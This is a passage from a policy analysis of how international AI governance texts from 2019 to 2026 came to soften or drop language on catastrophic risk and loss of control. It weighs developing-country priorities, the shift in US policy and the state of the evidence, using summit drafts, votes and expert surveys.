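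Stories like these reach the press because there was a fight, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Four researchers at the Carnegie Institution for Science compared drafts with approved summaries more systematically and found that the approved versions were a bit longer but clearer, and generally not oversimplified, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* One of the four, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group behind one such summary, so he had some stake in the result.

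*Defogging Climate Change Communication* gives a less encouraging account, based on an IPCC lead author's experience. Scientists revise their chapters through repeated rounds of comments, and may avoid clear statements in response to criticism. The two findings are compatible, because comparing the last draft with the approved text will not show whether scientists had already softened a sentence before the governments met. Such a comparison would also miss any earlier softening in the Bletchley draft, which may have been mild on "control" because its drafters expected objections.

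The climate panel has a safeguard that AI declarations lack. Scientists attend the approval session, and each line of the summary has to agree with the underlying report, so a delegate who wants a weaker word has to argue with the people who wrote the chapter. At an AI summit, a delegate can ask to change "catastrophic" to "severe", or the reverse, without producing any evidence.

The slow procedure also benefits governments. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes how it makes them active participants and gives them ownership of the summary, which makes the findings harder to disown later. Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted the UN to involve member states in writing its AI assessments, much as the IPCC does. But they also warned that political interests can dilute findings, particularly when scientists assign likelihoods to uncertain future scenarios, which most claims about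 catastrophic AI risk involve. They proposed that a separate body of independent scientists report every year on advanced AI, without governments approving the text.

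## Did developing countries' priorities push catastrophic risk aside?

A common explanation for why governments would use the consensus rule to remove strong phrases is that most of them represent developing countries, which have more urgent worries than a disaster at a frontier AI company. This fits the UN's texts fairly well, but it explains less about the New Delhi summit than one might expect, and it can't explain the texts that rich countries wrote without developing countries.

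### The case for putting access first

At the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). The bloc argued that AI could improve clinics, schools and farms, but only in countries with the computing power, data, energy, skills and money to use it. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, has almost the same sentence. It adds the concern that countries may end up relying on foreign systems that companies trained on those countries' own data.

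A government without a frontier laboratory can't make frontier models safer and gets little of the profit from them, but it can help rural hospitals get diagnostic tools that work in the local language. For such a government, too little AI is itself a danger. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), an expert report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, calls this danger "missed uses".

Some governments also suspect that talk of extreme danger will be used to justify withholding technology. If governments agree that a model could kill millions of people, the natural next step is to restrict who may have it. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty works roughly this way, and India has never joined it, calling it discriminatory. At the Security Council in September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS's *What the UN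 Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* takes as a reference to US export controls. The US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide probably did not ease this fear.

Someone can hold this suspicion and still believe the risk is real. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, the Indian commentator Mithun MK (2026) supports a temporary, verifiable pause in frontier AI development, but adds that American and Chinese companies must not be able to use it to preserve their lead.

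Indian officials again argued for inclusion in September 2026, while other leaders were asking for oversight of frontier models. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, called for a greater role for the Global South, according to Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026). He also chaired a meeting of like-minded Global South countries in New York, which Hindustan Times reported under the headline *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that because India isn't yet pushing the frontier, wider adoption and its consequences concern it more immediately than a slowdown.

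### The 118 countries outside the room

The strongest statistic behind this explanation comes from the UN advisory body. It took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which countries were party to each:

- the OECD principles and the G20 principles, both from 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention
- a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
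- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement

Only the seven G7 countries were party to all of them, and 118 countries were party to none.

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
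| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |

Bletchley and the Seoul ministerial statement, two of the three texts that score above level 1, are on the list. The 118 governments therefore have no earlier wording of their own to defend when a text leaves out "catastrophic".

But the figure also counts against the explanation, because a country that did not help negotiate a text cannot have softened it. Almost no developing countries were represented when OECD ministers wrote their level 1 principles in 2019.

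Costa Rica's co-chair of the safety session in Geneva repeated the number in July 2026, describing 118 countries as "not meaningfully engaged" in the main discussions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. That overstates the finding, because the advisory body left out UNESCO's recommendation and the General Assembly's resolutions, in which nearly all of these countries took part. The number is also becoming outdated. Twelve African countries have endorsed the New Delhi declaration since the count, and at least six of them must be among the 118, because only six African countries had joined any of the seven initiatives.

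### China's resolution of July 2024

On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 without a vote. The resolution was about capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI. China led the resolution, more than 140 countries sponsored it, and the United States supported it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

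The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (July 2024) is the clearest case of development language replacing risk language. The US-led resolution of March 2024 has a long sentence on what "improper or malicious" design and use of AI could lead to, from discrimination to accidents. The July resolution has the same opening, down to the phrase "without adequate safeguards", but in place of the list of dangers it says only that such conduct "could pose potential risks and challenges". In the July resolution, the General Assembly also describes the eradication of poverty as the greatest global challenge for sustainable development and resolves to close the AI divide while "minimizing its risks".

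Both resolutions are at level 1, so the change doesn't show on the scale. The dropped list did not mention catastrophe. The United States, which builds more frontier models than any other country, had already produced a text that left it out.

The Chinese resolution also touches on the fear that technology will be withheld. In it, the Assembly called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, strongly criticised a proposed US rule on investment in Chinese AI when he spoke about the resolution. China builds frontier models itself, so its interest in the subject differs from Botswana's, but a paragraph against barriers can serve both countries.

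### What people asked for before Geneva

From January 2026 the organisers of the Global Dialogue held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups, including civil society, companies and academics, put safety first.

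This looks like good evidence that governments' development priorities push safety down the list, but it is weaker evidence about the Global South. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. Many of the people who ranked safety first therefore probably live in developing countries. ITU describes a split between governments and everyone else, but gives no breakdown by region and doesn't state how many governments answered. "Safety" is also a broad word, and someone worried about chatbots and children could rank it first without considering extinction.

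Aneja and Gupta, of the Goa research group Digital Futures Lab, criticise the Dialogue's development framing itself, with its "techno-developmentalist" assumption that more access to AI is always desirable. They see a symptom of this assumption in the organisers' decision to schedule opportunities and access ahead of safety and human rights. In their view, that order hides the question of who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. They are asking for mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines, which is much more than most rich governments have offered.

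The session gave safety a prominent place. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (Kawamori, 2026), a preview for the UN's news service, opened with the question of whether AI could benefit everyone without such harm, and a thematic discussion on safety ran for nearly three hours. Yet the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found convergence on only four points, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need to cooperate. None of the four mentions catastrophe or loss of control.

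A bloc's joint position is a consensus text, so it is poor evidence of what any one member would write alone. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China. Uruguay's delegation read out that statement, but Uruguay's own statement called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The omission also shows that catastrophic risk is not the only subject left out.

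### New Delhi

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 should be the strongest case for this explanation. It was the first in the series hosted by a developing country, and its declaration is the only one of the thirteen texts at level 0. TIME reports that governments originally designed the summits to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. According to DW, India named its own the AI Impact Summit and emphasised "inclusive growth" and a "sustainable future".

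The text India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published opens with a Sanskrit motto about the welfare and happiness of all. Its seven pillars, called "chakras", cover skills, social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and growth. Nearly every pillar includes a voluntary measure, such as a charter on spreading AI widely, a collection of successful uses for others to copy, a network of scientific institutions, or guidance on retraining workers. The pillar on trust includes a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared store of technical tools and benchmarks.

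India had settled the wording early. The Council of the European Union circulated the revised draft of 10 February, and on 13 February it sent delegations the declaration that the European Commission was to endorse. The final text differs from the revised draft only in spelling, grammar and a blank for the number of countries. If anyone removed a sentence about risk, they did so before the 10 February draft. The word "revised" implies that there was at least one earlier version.

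The final delay was to gather more signatures. On the Friday, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 participants had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he said, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). The declaration came out on the Saturday, signed by 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The ministry's list has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund, which probably explains why published counts differ.

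Critics disliked the result for different reasons. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, contrasted the absence of the words "risk" and "safety" with their repeated use at Bletchley. She attributed the text's broad support to its lack of firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted by Free Malaysia Today (2026), called it "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took the American signature as a sign that the industry approved of the agenda. Her complaint was about weak protection of the public, and it could apply equally to a text full of warnings. An AFP news agency report in the Oman Observer described the tone on safety as cautious, which seems to give the text too much credit, since it names no risks.

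Defenders mostly spoke about who was included. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, congratulated India and argued that a few wealthy countries or billionaires must not decide AI's future, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw also spoke of collective solutions for reducing risk, and that the summit produced voluntary commitments on frontier AI. The EU's Henna Virkkunen praised India's leadership but insisted that governments could not ignore safety and security, according to NDTV's *Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored* (2026). The EU then endorsed a text that did not contain the word "safety".

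Developing countries' priorities probably didn't push risk out of the New Delhi declaration, because most of those priorities are missing from it too. The Group of 77 asks for financing, technology transfer and capacity-building, but none of these terms appears in the text, and neither does "developing countries" or "divide". "Voluntary" appears ten times. Governments did recognise the importance of affordable access, but they only "take note" of the charter meant to promote it, which in diplomatic usage implies neither approval nor disapproval. Resolution 78/311 is far more demanding on every one of these points. The host seems to have removed anything that might have stopped a government from signing, rather than favoured development over safety.

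### Do texts get softer as more developing countries join?

If developing countries were softening the wording, the naming level should fall as their share rises. Counting members of the Group of 77 and China as developing countries gives a rough check, since the group includes Singapore and Saudi Arabia but not Mexico.

| Text | Members of the Group of 77 and China | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 12 of 28 countries | 3 |
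| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 of 27 | 2 |
| Hiroshima code | 0 of 7 | 2 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 1 of 10 | 1 |
| OECD principles, revised | 3 of 38 | 1 |
| G7 statements of 2025 and 2026 | 0 of 7 | 1 |
| General Assembly resolutions | about two-thirds of 193 | 1 |
| New Delhi declaration | 42 of 90 | 0 |

Members of the developing countries' bloc made up 43% of the countries that endorsed the Bletchley text, which is the strongest, and 47% of those that endorsed the New Delhi text, which is the weakest. In Seoul, ten members of the bloc endorsed the ministers' text and one endorsed the leaders' weaker text.

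The twelve developing countries at Bletchley, including Brazil, China, India and Kenya, are not a typical sample, because the British government chose whom to invite and probably left out governments likely to object. Still, some developing countries went further and joined the national leaders' call of September 2026.

Rich countries have also written soft texts on their own. France hosted the Paris summit, whose statement named only risks to information integrity. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the G7 updated the reporting framework for its Hiroshima code in May 2026, but that the G7 leaders' texts a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process. It also describes a June 2026 statement by the United States and 34 other countries in favour of a "pro-growth approach to AI". At the Security Council in September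 2025, the American delegate dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", while other countries repeatedly voiced concern about it, according to CSIS.

The idea that developing countries' priorities pushed catastrophic risk aside is more plausible if it refers to who drafts a text and chooses its subject, as China did with resolution 78/311. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, met in New Delhi in September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown. By Mithun MK's account, they listed safety alongside access, innovation and growth, and proposed no restraint on frontier development.

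### Whether both can go in one text

A declaration can address development without dropping its warnings about catastrophic risk. The Bletchley Declaration covers inclusive AI, sustainable development and "catastrophic" harm in one short text. Declarations have no page limit, so including a sentence on computing power doesn't require cutting one on loss of control.

Negotiating time and goodwill are more limited than space in the text, so delegations may still give up language on catastrophic risk to get language on development, or the reverse. They could also make a deal that keeps both. The Group of 77 accepted that human oversight and safeguards are essential, then added that such principles "must be accompanied by concrete support". This comes close to making support a condition of its agreement, although money that goes mainly into adopting AI may not make anyone safer.

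Developing countries' priorities and catastrophic risk also overlap in substance. "One of the least-discussed AI divides is the lack of oversight capacity," Aneja said in Geneva, according to eTrade for all. A health ministry that can't test a model must trust the seller, whether the worry is a wrong diagnosis or something much worse. Most computing power is in the United States and China, and Costa Rica's co-chair warned: "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." Countries with more computing power have more influence over which risks researchers measure, and in which languages. She added that models often perform less safely in languages with little digital data, so safety tests run mainly in English could miss failures in those languages.

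Civil-society groups have already combined developing countries' priorities with concern about catastrophic risk. The Global South Alliance and a partner coalition attacked the "neocolonial structures of development" behind AI, in a statement summarised in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. Both also contributed to a joint report calling for red lines, including one against AI that enhances chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged India's government to shape AI safety in a way that sets an example for emerging economies.

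A sentence that addressed both catastrophic risk and developing countries' priorities might read: "Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and every country needs the means to test for it." It would score a 3, and it would give a finance minister in Nairobi a reason to support the warning about catastrophic harm. It would also raise the question of who pays for the testing. Rich governments have so far preferred voluntary funds.

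## How much did the change in United States policy after January 2025 matter?

Kraus names the Trump administration's influence as the main reason liberal democracies turned away from AI safety in 2025. The dates only partly support this. When Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, France had already planned a summit about opportunity, and governments had adopted many mild texts while the United States still favoured international work on AI. American pressure probably mattered more in the G7, which can't issue a joint text without the United States.

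### The record before 2025

According to the Washington think tank CSIS, the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments, in 2020. The United States went further under President Biden, endorsing the Bletchley Declaration and both Seoul texts and leading the drafting of resolution 78/265. In 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, though it sought exemptions for private companies.

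Kraus reports that Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said the G7's Hiroshima code was "built heavily upon" promises that AI companies had made to the White House. So some of the most specific wording about danger in any G7 text may have originated in Washington.

In December 2024, the last full month of the Biden presidency, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council briefing on AI. The United Nations listed the briefing as a "signature event" of the United States' month as Council president. In the British statement to the meeting, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Kariuki thanked the United States for its "international leadership" in governing AI.

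Even this friendlier United States did not write strong words about catastrophe. Resolution 78/265 was its own text, and it is at level 1.

### Refusals in speeches, signatures on texts

Vice President JD Vance signalled the change in Paris in February 2025, when he said he was "not here to talk about AI safety", according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank. He also warned that restrictions would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". But he called for international regimes that would foster AI rather than strangle it, so he was not yet objecting to international rules as such.

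A few months later the government renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kraus notes that the renamed center gained the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Britain had already changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name of its institute. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that criticised vague codes of conduct for promoting "cultural agendas" and accused China of gaining influence in the bodies that write such codes.

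By September the objection had broadened, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He listed "so-called existential risk," social equity and "climate catastrophism" as dangers to progress. Axios (2025) concluded that if AI causes a disaster, the United States may not be part of any global agreement on dealing with it.

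A year later Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). According to the Center on International Cooperation, Kratsios warned the Security Council the next day that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The administration's conduct over actual texts was much less consistent than these speeches suggest.

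| Date | Occasion | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris statement | Did not sign |
| June 2025 | G7 statement on AI for prosperity, Kananaskis | Accepted it |
| August 2025 | General Assembly resolution 79/325 on the UN panel and dialogue | Let it pass without a vote |
| September 2025 | Security Council debate | Rejected global governance of AI |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the UN panel's members | Asked for a vote and voted no |
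| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Endorsed it |
| June 2026 | G7 growth statement, Évian | Accepted it |
| July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | Took part at working level |
| September 2026 | General Assembly and Security Council | Rejected global governance of AI |

Five of the thirteen texts scored earlier date from after the inauguration, and the United States refused only the Paris one. CSIS took the September 2025 speech as a sign of scepticism even towards voluntary compacts, but five months later the United States endorsed one in New Delhi. Kratsios had repeated there the day before that the United States "totally" rejected global governance, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The administration seems willing to accept a joint text as long as it creates no authority over American companies.

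### The Paris summit

After Bletchley, France won the right to host the next full summit and renamed it the AI Action Summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the RUSI commentary as a participant, describes how far the subject had moved by February 2025. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, and the European Commission's president then announced a €200 billion fund. The organisers gave the new International AI Safety Report a back room. Groups that wanted to present work on security threats or companies' safety frameworks hastily booked hotels around the city.

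The main topic of conversation on the first morning was a leaked draft, dated 30 January, of the summit statement. Transformer's *Leaked* printed it in full, so readers can check what the hosts had kept from the two earlier summits.

| Bletchley and Seoul | Paris draft of 30 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Nothing similar |
| Risks from misuse and from "issues of control" | "risks of AI to information integrity" |
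| A promise to build risk-based policies | "Safety" as one item in a "global reflection" that also takes in gender equality, languages and intellectual property |
| Thresholds for severe risk, with proposals due before the Paris summit | No mention of thresholds |
| Companies' promises to write safety frameworks | A sentence noting earlier "voluntary commitments" |

The missing thresholds are the most awkward omission, since the draft neither reported progress nor set a new date.

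The hosts did not replace catastrophic risk with a serious treatment of present harms. On energy and jobs, the draft mostly offered observatories to study AI's effects. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the text "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, called the energy observatory an important step but wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

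The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign, apparently for different reasons. The British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". The American reason is less certain, but RUSI reports wide speculation that the language on diversity and inclusivity was part of it.

If both explanations are right, the hosts could not easily have satisfied both governments. A clearer passage on global governance might have persuaded Britain to join and given the United States another reason to stay out. More text on national security might have suited both. But Britain may also have had reasons it did not state, since Bradley had argued before the summit that if the United States stayed out, Britain should consider doing the same.

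### Who softened the Paris text

The risk wording hardly changed between the draft of 30 January and the summit. The draft already contained the sentence on information integrity that puts the published statement at level 1, and both texts use the word "safety" four times.

The new administration had been in office for ten days when that draft was written. Its advisers could have spoken to the French during the transition, but neither Transformer nor RUSI describes any such contact. The French also had their own reasons, since Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence".

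France's turn goes back at least to 2023, so the 2024 American election did not cause it. Kraus notes that in late 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose AI models. They argued for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could compete. About eighteen months earlier, France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to cover those models. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French digital minister, had warned that compliance costs could put it out of business.

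There is one report of a direct American demand. According to RUSI, The Times wrote during the summit that the United States had stipulated that the statement must not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. The leaked draft did not mention existential risk, so there was nothing to remove. It did discuss AI and the environment, and it cited General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact. The published statement kept references to both the environment and the United Nations. If The Times was right, the French refused the two demands that would have required changes to the draft.

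The hosts also kept "inclusive" and "sustainable", the words most likely to offend the new administration, in the title. Transformer predicted before the summit that American officials would probably not sign. If the hosts had been cutting words to keep American support, they would have cut those two first.

The American election may have mattered in a different way, because some government has to propose strong wording, and the United States had been among those working on these texts in 2023 and 2024. A Biden delegation might have asked what had happened to the Seoul thresholds, but it was gone by the time governments were settling the Paris text. That left Britain as the most obvious government to press the point, and it ended up not signing the statement. It's impossible to know whether American support would have moved the French, who had put a lot of effort into changing the subject.

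### Words left out in advance

The G7 is a better place to look for American influence. Its texts need every leader's agreement, so the other six leaders and their officials try to guess what the American leader would reject. As a result, he doesn't often need to object.

The other G7 leaders had plenty of reason to be cautious before the Kananaskis summit. In the first half of 2025 Trump had imposed tariffs on allies and talked of annexing Canada, that year's host. Kraus suggests that leaders trying to calm these tensions would hesitate to push AI policies that differed from Washington's. The resulting statement on AI for prosperity left out both deepfake fraud and biological threats, so it was milder on present harms as well as on catastrophic ones.

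The timing of the change in G7 texts also fits the shift in United States policy. In 2024, G7 ministers still noted risk repeatedly in an action plan on AI at work, so the change came between then and June 2025. In the summit series, by contrast, the host had changed course well before the inauguration.

Kraus himself lists other possible explanations: industry lobbying, competition with China and growing evidence that AI is useful and profitable. Any of these could have led Canada to choose prosperity as the subject of the Kananaskis statement. No draft of the statement has surfaced that would show whether somebody proposed a sentence on safety that was then left out.

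The G7 leaders' treatment of the Hiroshima code suggests that the change in United States policy mattered. They still mentioned the code at Kananaskis. A month later, the White House plan attacked codes of conduct. The leaders left the code out at Évian, as Tanner and colleagues observe, only weeks after the group had updated its reporting framework.

That update makes an outright American veto less likely, since a government determined to end the process could have blocked the update as well. It looks more as if officials continued the work while leaders avoided naming it. The leaders had a reason that has little to do with catastrophe, because the code touches on misinformation, diversity and climate change, which the White House wanted removed from an American government framework on AI risk. Kraus also describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a polite name for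 left-wing social policy. Because the code lists bioweapons and bias together, anyone who objects to either subject has a reason to attack it.

At Évian, the United States also accepted detailed joint commitments on some dangers. The leaders adopted a declaration on protecting minors online that includes AI systems suited to the user's age and coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Tanner and colleagues describe this as a move towards a harmonised framework among advanced economies. On frontier models, the leaders referred only to "potential risks". Washington's dislike of international rules can't fully explain that difference, because the passage on children comes closer to a rule than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

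The New Delhi declaration may be another case of drafters leaving out words in advance. "Inclusive" appears four times in the Paris statement, which the United States refused to sign, but never in the New Delhi text, which it endorsed. The New Delhi text also drops "risk" and "safety". India wanted as many signatures as possible, and leaving out the language of both inclusion and risk avoided objections from Washington and nearly everywhere else. The American signature alone therefore doesn't show whose objections the drafters were trying to avoid.

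### Writing without the United States

American hostility could in theory have made some texts stronger, because once a reluctant government leaves the negotiations, the others no longer have to find wording it would accept.

This didn't happen in Paris, because the refusal came too late. EU governments had already approved the wording, and nobody reopened it after Vance's speech. The 58 countries that signed therefore kept the level 1 text, although two of the governments most likely to argue about it had left.

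The UN is a better test, because the United States can be outvoted there. In February 2026 only Paraguay joined it in voting against the appointment of the scientific panel's members, and the panel started work anyway. In September 2026 the panel published a brief warning of what Borenstein summarized as a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The United States had failed to stop the panel, but scientists wrote the warning and no government had to agree to it.

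Governments have used the same freedom less boldly. At the September 2025 Security Council debate, Russia's delegate said that a race for AI could, like the arms race, "pose an existential risk to humanity's future", according to the United Nations transcript. The UN's summary of the debate, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, reported that speakers saw a possible existential threat in the misuse or weaponisation of AI. Fourteen months later, Russia sponsored its own AI resolution over American objections, but apparently left out the phrase its delegate had used.

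### What the dates allow

Eight of the thirteen texts date from before the inauguration and five from after it. All three texts above level 1 are among the first eight. This is only weak evidence that the change in United States policy softened the wording, because if the thirteen levels had fallen in random order, all three would land among the first eight about 20% of the time.

The earlier texts are also hard to explain by United States policy. Five of the eight are at level 1. One is the OECD's 2019 text, from Trump's first term, and the other four date from 2024, when Biden was president.

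For the summits, the answer again depends on which Seoul text is used. The wording fell three levels between Bletchley and New Delhi. If the leaders' declaration represents Seoul, two of those levels had been lost by May 2024. If the ministers' statement represents it, one level was lost at each of Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The French draft explains the drop in Paris better than anything the new administration did. On either count, American policy after January 2025 could plausibly explain only the level lost at New Delhi, and India had its own reasons for that change.

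The UN texts were at level 1 under both presidents, so they show no effect. The G7 texts fell from 2 to 1, the only fall after the inauguration with no sign that another government started it. But the two G7 texts have different purposes, since one is a code for developers of advanced models and the other is a statement about growth.

### Officials who accept the danger

American officials still acknowledged that AI carries risks. In the September 2025 speech, Kratsios warned that improper use of AI could erode deterrence and "create destabilizing effects". In 2026 Trump told the General Assembly, "Every major new technology brings challenges, and superintelligence is no exception," then mocked people who expect AI to "kill us all". He promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", but also to watch it closely, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards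 at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Kratsios's argument had also changed. In 2025 he treated existential risk as an ideological fixation. In September 2026 he told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global structures, as quoted in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Someone who finds those worries reasonable could still accept the later argument.

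The government had also acted at home. In May 2026 the renamed institute announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. On 2 June Trump signed an order setting up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models", with up to 30 days of voluntary government access before a launch. The order that led Anthropic to shut down two models followed later that month. According to Tanner and colleagues, the 2 June order rules out mandatory licensing and puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency in the lead. This suggests that officials were thinking mainly of cyberattacks and national security, which falls short of accepting that people could permanently lose control of AI.

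An American negotiator with these views could in principle sign the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm, which sets up no institution. The difficulty is that other governments now attach calls for global standards or regulation to such sentences. At the same Security Council meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI a possible "risk to humanity as a whole" and asked for common standards on testing. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, replied that the companies were right and that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. The French foreign minister, whose government had hosted the Paris summit nineteen months earlier, compared AI to the atom and called for international regulation.

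If the United States admits the danger in a joint text, it therefore gives others an argument for the controls it rejects. It was more flexible where no international body stood to gain authority, and that September it reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

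## Did governments hold back because the evidence was too weak?

Anne Bouverot, who led the Paris summit for France, dismissed catastrophic risks, saying there was "no evidence" for them. Her reason had nothing to do with Washington or developing countries. Many officials probably agreed, and in 2023 or 2024 that was a respectable position. If a lack of evidence kept strong words out of the negotiated texts, much of the mild wording needs no political explanation, because the drafters were trying to be accurate.

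One way to test this is to compare the governments' texts with expert reports from about the same date. The people who write those reports read roughly the same research as governments' advisers, but they don't need foreign ministries to accept each phrase. Their reports should be soft too if weak evidence explains the governments' soft wording, and plainer if politics explains it.

An expert report that states a catastrophic risk plainly shows that informed people thought the evidence was good enough to publish. A mildly worded report is harder to interpret, because the experts may have found the evidence weak or may have held back for other reasons.

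### What experts feared in 2024

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024, the same month the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact. The report draws on a survey that the UN's technology office ran from 13 to 25 May. Staff invited experts from their own and the advisory body's networks, then kept adding people from regions that are often left out. The 348 experts who responded came from 68 countries, and about half were from the UN's Western group.

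Each expert rated, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), how worried they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. The table gives the results that the report highlights.

| Kind of harm | Experts concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
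| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | Under 50% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | Under 50% |

The survey gave loss of control as an example of one harm, "unintended autonomous actions". Western experts rated this harm 2.95 on average, the lowest of their 14 scores. Experts from the rest of the world rated it 3.28, and the gap between the two groups was larger for only one other harm. These ratings count against the view that loss of control worries only rich countries.

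The survey is probably the best support for the evidence explanation. Damage to the integrity of information ranked highest, and it was the only risk that governments named in Paris nine months later. That fits a drafter who wanted to include only what most experts feared in the near term. But such a drafter would also have included crime and terrorism, which worried 72% of the experts, and the Paris statement names neither.

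The survey also provides little evidence about catastrophic risk, because it asked only about the 18 months ending in November 2025. An expert who expected people to lose control of AI in 2030 could honestly have answered "not concerned".

The advisory body chose a similarly short horizon for the report itself. Its members wrote that they had met people who feared "darker futures", including extinction, but had focused on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science". Their long list of AI risks has no entry for loss of control. Near the end, they named "the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems" as one development that might one day justify an international AI agency with enforcement powers. They also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for the threat to emerge.

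The report's own claims are at level 2. It reaches level 4 only if a coder counts a fear that the members reported but did not adopt. The Compact is at level 1, so the gap between the two texts is small. Some of the experts' restraint did come from what they thought science could support.

The OECD texts, however, suggest that weak evidence was not the reason. Ministers adopted the phrase "undesired behaviour" in May 2024, and six months later the OECD's report on future AI risks listed poor methods for aligning AI with human values among its ten priority risks. That May, ministers also left out the reason for the new clause, loss of control, although the OECD had given it to them only nine days earlier. The evidence can hardly have changed in that time.

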